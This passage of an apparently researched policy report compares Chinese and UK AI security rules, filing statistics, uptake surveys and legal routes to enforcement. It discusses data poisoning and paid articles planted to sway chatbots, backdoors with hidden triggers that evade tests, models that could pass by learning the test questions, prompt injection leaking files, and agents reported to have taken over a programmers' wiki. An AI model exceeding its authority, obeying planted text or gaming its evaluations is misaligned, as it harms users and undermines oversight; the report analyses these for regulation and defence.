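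| | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services filed nationally | 748 | 1,245 |
| Applications registered locally | 435 | 955 |

Providers completed 497 national filings in ten months, more than the 446 in all of 2025. The CAC did not publish the number of refusals, so the totals do not show how strict the reviews are. Registration relies heavily on the original filing. If a filed model has a backdoor that its assessment missed, every application that calls the model may inherit it.

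Regulators also act against products already on the market. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is over six times the number of filed services and registered applications combined, so most of the products had probably been neither filed nor registered. However, in the introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

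### Official warnings about poisoned data and AI agents

China's Ministry of State Security warned in August 2025 about threats that these sampling tests would mostly miss. It described contaminated training data as a fundamental challenge to AI safety, according to *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025). The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, 2025) illustrated the warning with figures from research it did not name. Harmful output rose by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training data was false text, and by 7.2% when 0.001% was.

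If those percentages refer to documents, a sample of 4,000 would have a 33% chance of including at least one false document at the higher level and a 4% chance at the lower. The human check allows up to 4% unacceptable content, which is hundreds of times more than either level.

In *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* (2026), the ministry wrote about a trade in AI "poisoning" that the Chinese technology publication 数据猿 has described. Businesses pay marketing firms to fill the web with articles that lead chatbots to recommend their products. The term covers text planted for training, fine-tuning or retrieval, so it is wider than ETSI's definition of data poisoning. The wider meaning suits the trade because these articles can influence a chatbot through either training or retrieval. But GB/T 45654 applies its 5%, 96% and 98% limits only to training data, so a provider has to rely on monitoring inputs and outputs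 for articles that a chatbot retrieves after launch.

Some of this marketing is ordinary promotion and remains lawful. In an interview in *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (张 and 王, 2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft GB/T 45654, drew the line at technical interference that makes AI produce false information. The article also quotes a data annotator whose team checks samples of open-source data by hand and scans all of it with a model, scoring grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy. The model scan covers ten times as much of the data as the software check in the standard's appendix, but a document with a hidden trigger could still score well on all five criteria.

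The ministry issued advice on AI agents on 17 September 2026, after agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German programmers' wiki during tests. *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, includes the ministry's advice to give agents clear limits and fixed permissions. The ministry also advised users not to casually let agents browse the internet or edit content, and to stop an agent that exceeds its authority and keep the records. The advice is similar to the least privilege provision in EN 304 223, but it is a public safety notice that providers have no duty to follow.

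### Checkable numbers and uncounted risks

Exact numbers make it possible to show that a provider has failed. If 120 of 1,000 answers contain a listed risk, the pass rate is 88%, and the provider cannot claim that its model met the requirement. Fixed sample sizes also prevent a provider from testing its model on only 20 easy questions.

The disadvantage of numeric tests is that they give providers good reason to concentrate on what the assessor counts. A team with a month left before filing would gain more by cutting unacceptable answers from 12% to 9% than by searching thoroughly for a backdoor, because the cut changes a fail to a pass, while a brief record of a search may satisfy the backdoor requirement.

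The output test may also be easier than it looks, because the provider writes the questions. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and should update it monthly, but GB/T 45654 does not forbid training the model on them, so a high score could mean that the model has learned the test. Even without such training, a backdoored model could pass if none of the questions contained its trigger.

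Better numeric tests are possible for prompt injection and data poisoning, but not for hidden functions. The standard could set a maximum success rate for prompt injection attacks. To test its filters against data poisoning, a provider could add 1,000 harmless imitations of poisoned documents to a copy of its corpus, run the filters and count how many imitations remained.

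## Who follows voluntary codes and how they become binding

The UK Code is voluntary, so its effect depends on how many organisations choose to follow it and whether anyone, such as a customer or regulator, requires the rest to. By contrast, a company usually has to file a chatbot with the Chinese authorities before offering it to the public there.

### Security firms that know the Code

The most detailed figures on uptake come from DSIT's July 2026 study of firms that sell security services. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 AI security providers for DSIT between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 92% had heard of the Code and 86% had heard of the ETSI standard. Half referred to the Code when creating or selling services, and 48% referred to the standard. ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, less than two weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents may have been thinking of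 the earlier technical specification.

Fewer firms said that they referred to the documents when dealing with clients (16% for the Code and 14% for the standard). Firms that knew the documents rated how much they would influence their work at an average of 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the most common answer was 5. Some said that the Code mainly confirmed what they already did, while others found its wording too general to implement.

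These firms are unusually well informed, because a code that tells companies to secure their AI gives AI security vendors a sales argument. DSIT also promoted the survey in its newsletter, whose readers were more likely than most to know the Code. The sample is small too. Even if it were a random draw from the 111 providers DSIT counted in 2026, the 50% figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

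To find out which services were available, the researchers described each principle in a short statement and asked firms whether they helped customers with it. Respondents did not see the provisions under each principle, so a firm could say it helped customers with testing without knowing what provision 5.2.5-1 requires.

The answers are still useful for finding gaps in the services on offer. Evaluating threats was a main aim of at least one service at 78% of firms, and testing was at 77%. But 27% offered nothing for disposing of data and models, and 16% offered nothing for security updates. No more than a handful of firms named the same service for deployment, maintenance or end of life. A company that wants help monitoring a live assistant for prompt injections may therefore have trouble finding an established service.

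Providers put the typical annual cost to a customer at zero for 35% of their AI security services and at £50,000 or more for 37%. DSIT concludes that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That conclusion is optimistic because a free service may not replace a £50,000 one, and some providers were still developing their products.

When asked what non-financial support would encourage them to offer more services, 71% of the firms chose higher demand from clients and 51% chose legislation. Both would bring them more business, so their answers are weak evidence that a law would make AI systems safer.

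### Ordinary businesses

The government's main cyber security survey is much less encouraging. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, questioned between August and December 2025. About 31% of the businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of those, 24% had security practices for managing AI risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no such plans. This means that only about 7% of all businesses had AI security practices. The survey did not cover whether those practices matched the Code.

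The survey's summary gives no figure for awareness of the AI Code, but it reports that 22% of businesses recognised a sister document, the Software Security Code of Practice, when prompted. In the provider study, 81% of software security firms recognised it. If awareness of the AI Code follows the same pattern, the 92% figure provides very little information about the companies that are supposed to apply it. Participants at a workshop on the Code run by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also worried that many organisations already using AI lacked the awareness or technical skill to manage its risks.

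The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found the survey clear and insightful, but criticised how it explains uncertainty. The difference between 22% and 81% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

Neither study measures compliance with the Code, and no study appears to have tested whether organisations that follow it suffer fewer successful attacks. The breaches survey could not easily show this because it counts only the attacks that organisations noticed, and its categories include phishing and ransomware but not prompt injection or data poisoning. If the accountant's assistant forwarded a spreadsheet without anyone noticing, the firm would probably not report an attack.

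### Customers, government buyers and insurers

The quickest way to make the Code binding is for a customer to put it in a contract. But few customers check even the ordinary security of their suppliers. According to DSIT and the Home Office, 15% of businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 11% require suppliers to hold any security certification. One medium-sized business bought a new customer database despite complaining that it did not support multi-factor authentication.

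Large businesses are adopting certification requirements for suppliers faster. The share requiring some certification rose from 21% to 41% in a year, and the share requiring Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26%. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for five basic kinds of protection, such as firewalls and software updates. It is voluntary, but central government has required it for some contracts since 2014.

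The history of Cyber Essentials suggests that purchasing pressure could lead many large companies, but few small ones, to adopt the AI Code. By late 2025, after more than a decade of pressure from buyers, 35% of large businesses said they held Cyber Essentials, compared with 5% of businesses overall. Certification rates understate good practice, since 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas the scheme covers.

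One provider in DSIT's study suggested requiring the AI Code in public procurement in the same way. This would be simpler than the American approach of writing new contract rules for defence suppliers, because the text already exists. But unlike Cyber Essentials, the AI Code has no certificate of its own, so a buyer would have to accept the supplier's word or pay for an assessment.

Insurers face the same difficulty, because nobody has measured how much the AI Code reduces losses. Almost half of businesses have some cyber insurance, though only 10% have a dedicated policy. One charity in the survey said that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials. An insurer could likewise offer a discount to companies that follow the AI Code, but it would need to know the reduction in losses to set the discount. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a company that falsely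 claimed to follow the Code could receive a reduced payout or none.

### Data protection law and reasonable care

Data protection law already applies when an attack exposes personal data. The UK General Data Protection Regulation requires "appropriate" security, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the risk, but does not list the measures. In March 2025 the UK's data protection regulator fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million after attackers got in through a customer account without multi-factor authentication. The regulator treated the lack of multi-factor authentication as a failure to provide appropriate security, even though the regulation never mentions it.

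The regulator could treat the AI Code in a similar way. If the accountant's assistant sent the salary spreadsheet to a stranger, the regulator could ask why the assistant had permission to open it, and point out that the government had published advice on permissions in January 2025. The regulator helped review the Code's implementation guide, so it would be familiar with that advice. This is probably the strongest existing legal route for giving the Code legal effect, but it covers only personal data, so it might not apply to a poisoned model that recommends one company's products over another's.

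A person or company harmed by an attack could also sue for negligence. The court would have to decide what a reasonably careful organisation would have done, and a code published by the government is good evidence of what was known and practical at the time, though it would not settle the case. Parliament has said that courts may consider breaches of the Highway Code when deciding liability, but it has made no such provision for the AI Code, so a judge could decide how much weight to give it.

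The claimant would also have to show that following the Code would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when no defence stops every injection. English negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses, so a customer who lost money would usually do better to sue for breach of contract, if the contract contained a suitable promise.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could apply directly to some AI suppliers. It would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set security duties for essential services such as energy and health. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

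The Bill would extend the regulations to data centres and to medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. This would add about 1,000 service providers, according to ADS Group's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*. The 12 sector regulators could also designate "critical suppliers" to the services they oversee.

Suppose a hospital uses an email assistant that a small company built on an American model. The hospital has duties under the existing regulations, and the company that runs its IT could come under the new ones. The assistant's seller and the model's developer would probably have duties only if a regulator designated them or they sold another service the regulations cover. A private accounting firm using the same assistant would normally get no direct protection from the Bill.

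Providers in scope would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter reports that the duty would cover significant incidents that compromised a system's security without disrupting the service. That matters for prompt injection, because an assistant that leaks a file usually keeps working normally. Data centres, managed service providers and some digital services would also have to notify customers likely to have been harmed.

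The government added AI to the Bill late. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own systems (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The same day, the Cabinet Office promised to consider how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government tabled an amendment a week later.

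Accounts of that amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith's (2026) critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith argues that if an energy company used a model, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers.

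Both accounts could be accurate, since a power can be broad even if it was taken for a modest purpose. Much will depend on later regulations. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of the main reforms need secondary legislation before they take effect.

Smith's main objection is that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation could delay their release there. The article cites research which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But Britain had no such law at the time, so the 7% figure does not show how much delay the Bill would add.

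Another set of amendments is more relevant to hidden functions. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers want the power to order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a supplier or to remove its products. Ministers could issue such an order even if no one had found a backdoor, which matters because testing may never find one. But they could also keep the supplier's name secret, so other users of the same model might never learn of the suspicion. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) adds that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

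There is no sign that the Bill would require anyone to follow the AI Code. A House of Lords committee complained in November that the Bill did not introduce the security standards the country needs (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Later regulations could refer to EN 304 223, much as British law already refers to an ETSI standard for connected devices.

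### How the rules for connected devices became law

Connected consumer devices are the closest precedent for the AI Code. Manufacturers used to ship many of them with the same password, often "admin". In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about 60 common factory logins, then used the devices to knock major websites offline.

The UK government responded with a voluntary code of 13 guidelines, which followed almost the same route through ETSI as the AI Code later did:

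| Step | Connected devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European standard | EN 303 645, June 2020 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None |
| Duties in force | 29 April 2024 | None |

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 let ministers set security requirements through regulations. The regulations they made in 2023 turned only the first three of the 13 guidelines into law:

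- A device's password must be unique to it or chosen by the user.
- The manufacturer must publish a way to report security problems.
- The manufacturer must state how long it will provide security updates.

The third rule sets no minimum period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short one. The other ten guidelines, including those on encrypting communications and checking input data, remained voluntary. A manufacturer can show it meets the password rule by following the matching provisions of EN 303 645, so part of the standard has legal effect without being compulsory.

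The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules. It can order a company to stop selling a product or to recall it, and can fine the company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. If the breach continues, it can fine the company another £20,000 a day.

Progress under the voluntary code was slow. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked more than 300 manufacturers worldwide to see whether they gave researchers a public way to report security flaws. In 2018, 9.7% did. Four years later about 27% did, although this was one of the cheapest guidelines to follow and governments had repeatedly said that they might make it compulsory. These figures cover manufacturers that may not sell in Britain, and they do not show how well companies have complied since 2024, but they suggest that a voluntary code alone does not change what most companies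 do.

### Which AI requirements could follow the same path

Five and a half years passed between the device code and the first legal duties. At the same pace, parts of the AI Code would become law in mid-2030. ETSI has moved faster this time, but Parliament has not yet begun to make the provisions legally binding.

The device rules were practical to enforce partly because they are easy to check. An inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords in a few minutes, and the result will still be true next year. Some provisions of EN 304 223 are nearly as simple:

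| Provision | How an inspector could check it | Suitability as a simple legal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-4, publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Look on the company's website | Good |
| 5.2.4-1.2, release hashes for shared model components | Compute the hash and compare it | Good |
| 5.2.4-2, document the sources of public training data | Ask for the records of a random sample | Fair, if the law says what to record |
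| 5.1.2-6, limit permissions to what the system needs | Compare the permissions with the system's tasks | Poor, because need is a matter of judgement |
| 5.1.2-2, withstand attacks | Attack each version thousands of times | Poor |

If Parliament took the same approach to AI as it did to devices, it would probably choose rules from the top of this table. That law would be worth having, since the first rule is almost identical to one that device makers already follow. But it would protect least against indirect prompt injection, where a test result can go out of date as soon as attackers improve.

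A rule for the software around the model would be a closer equivalent to a ban on default passwords. A law could require the user's approval before an assistant that has just read a stranger's message sends anything to a new address. An inspector could test this by replacing the model with a program that always tries to send something to a new address without approval.

Such a rule would make an assistant less useful by removing tasks or adding requests for approval, whereas the password ban hardly affected what a camera could do. The rule would also need different wording for a coding agent, a web browser and a purchasing system, and it might soon become outdated as technology changes. It would still be easier to enforce than a general duty to withstand attacks.

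The device law itself offers little help. A smart speaker that runs a language model must meet the three existing rules, but it could do so and still follow instructions hidden in a calendar invitation.

### Research that scores frameworks for gaps

Making a code binding helps only if following it makes systems more secure. Some researchers have tested whether security standards do this by assuming an organisation follows them to the letter and listing what could still go wrong.

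In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for security problems that would remain even if organisations fully complied with three American standards, which cover tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid. They found 148. Experts from organisations that used the standards examined 49 of these problems. They confirmed that 36 existed in their own workplaces, judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere, and rejected three. This is good evidence that an organisation can comply fully and remain exposed, though it does not show how often attackers exploit the gaps.

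In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an AI risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 concerns and combined the ratings of these concerns into scores for severity, exposure to attack, unresolved risks and underlying causes. By their count, the NIST framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the UK toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

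Those percentages look more exact than they are. The researchers decided what counted as a concern, so splitting one broad concern into three would change the score. A figure of 69% also doesn't mean that 69% of attacks would succeed. The three documents have different purposes too. The UK toolkit is meant to help organisations protect personal data, so it unsurprisingly omits many security measures. The study did not score the UK AI Code or EN 304 223.

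The list of concerns is more useful than the scores because a standards body can correct each item. Applying the method to EN 304 223 would quickly show that operators must keep logs but need not analyse them. ETSI could fix that by changing one "should" to "shall", but the vague word "withstand" would be harder to fix.
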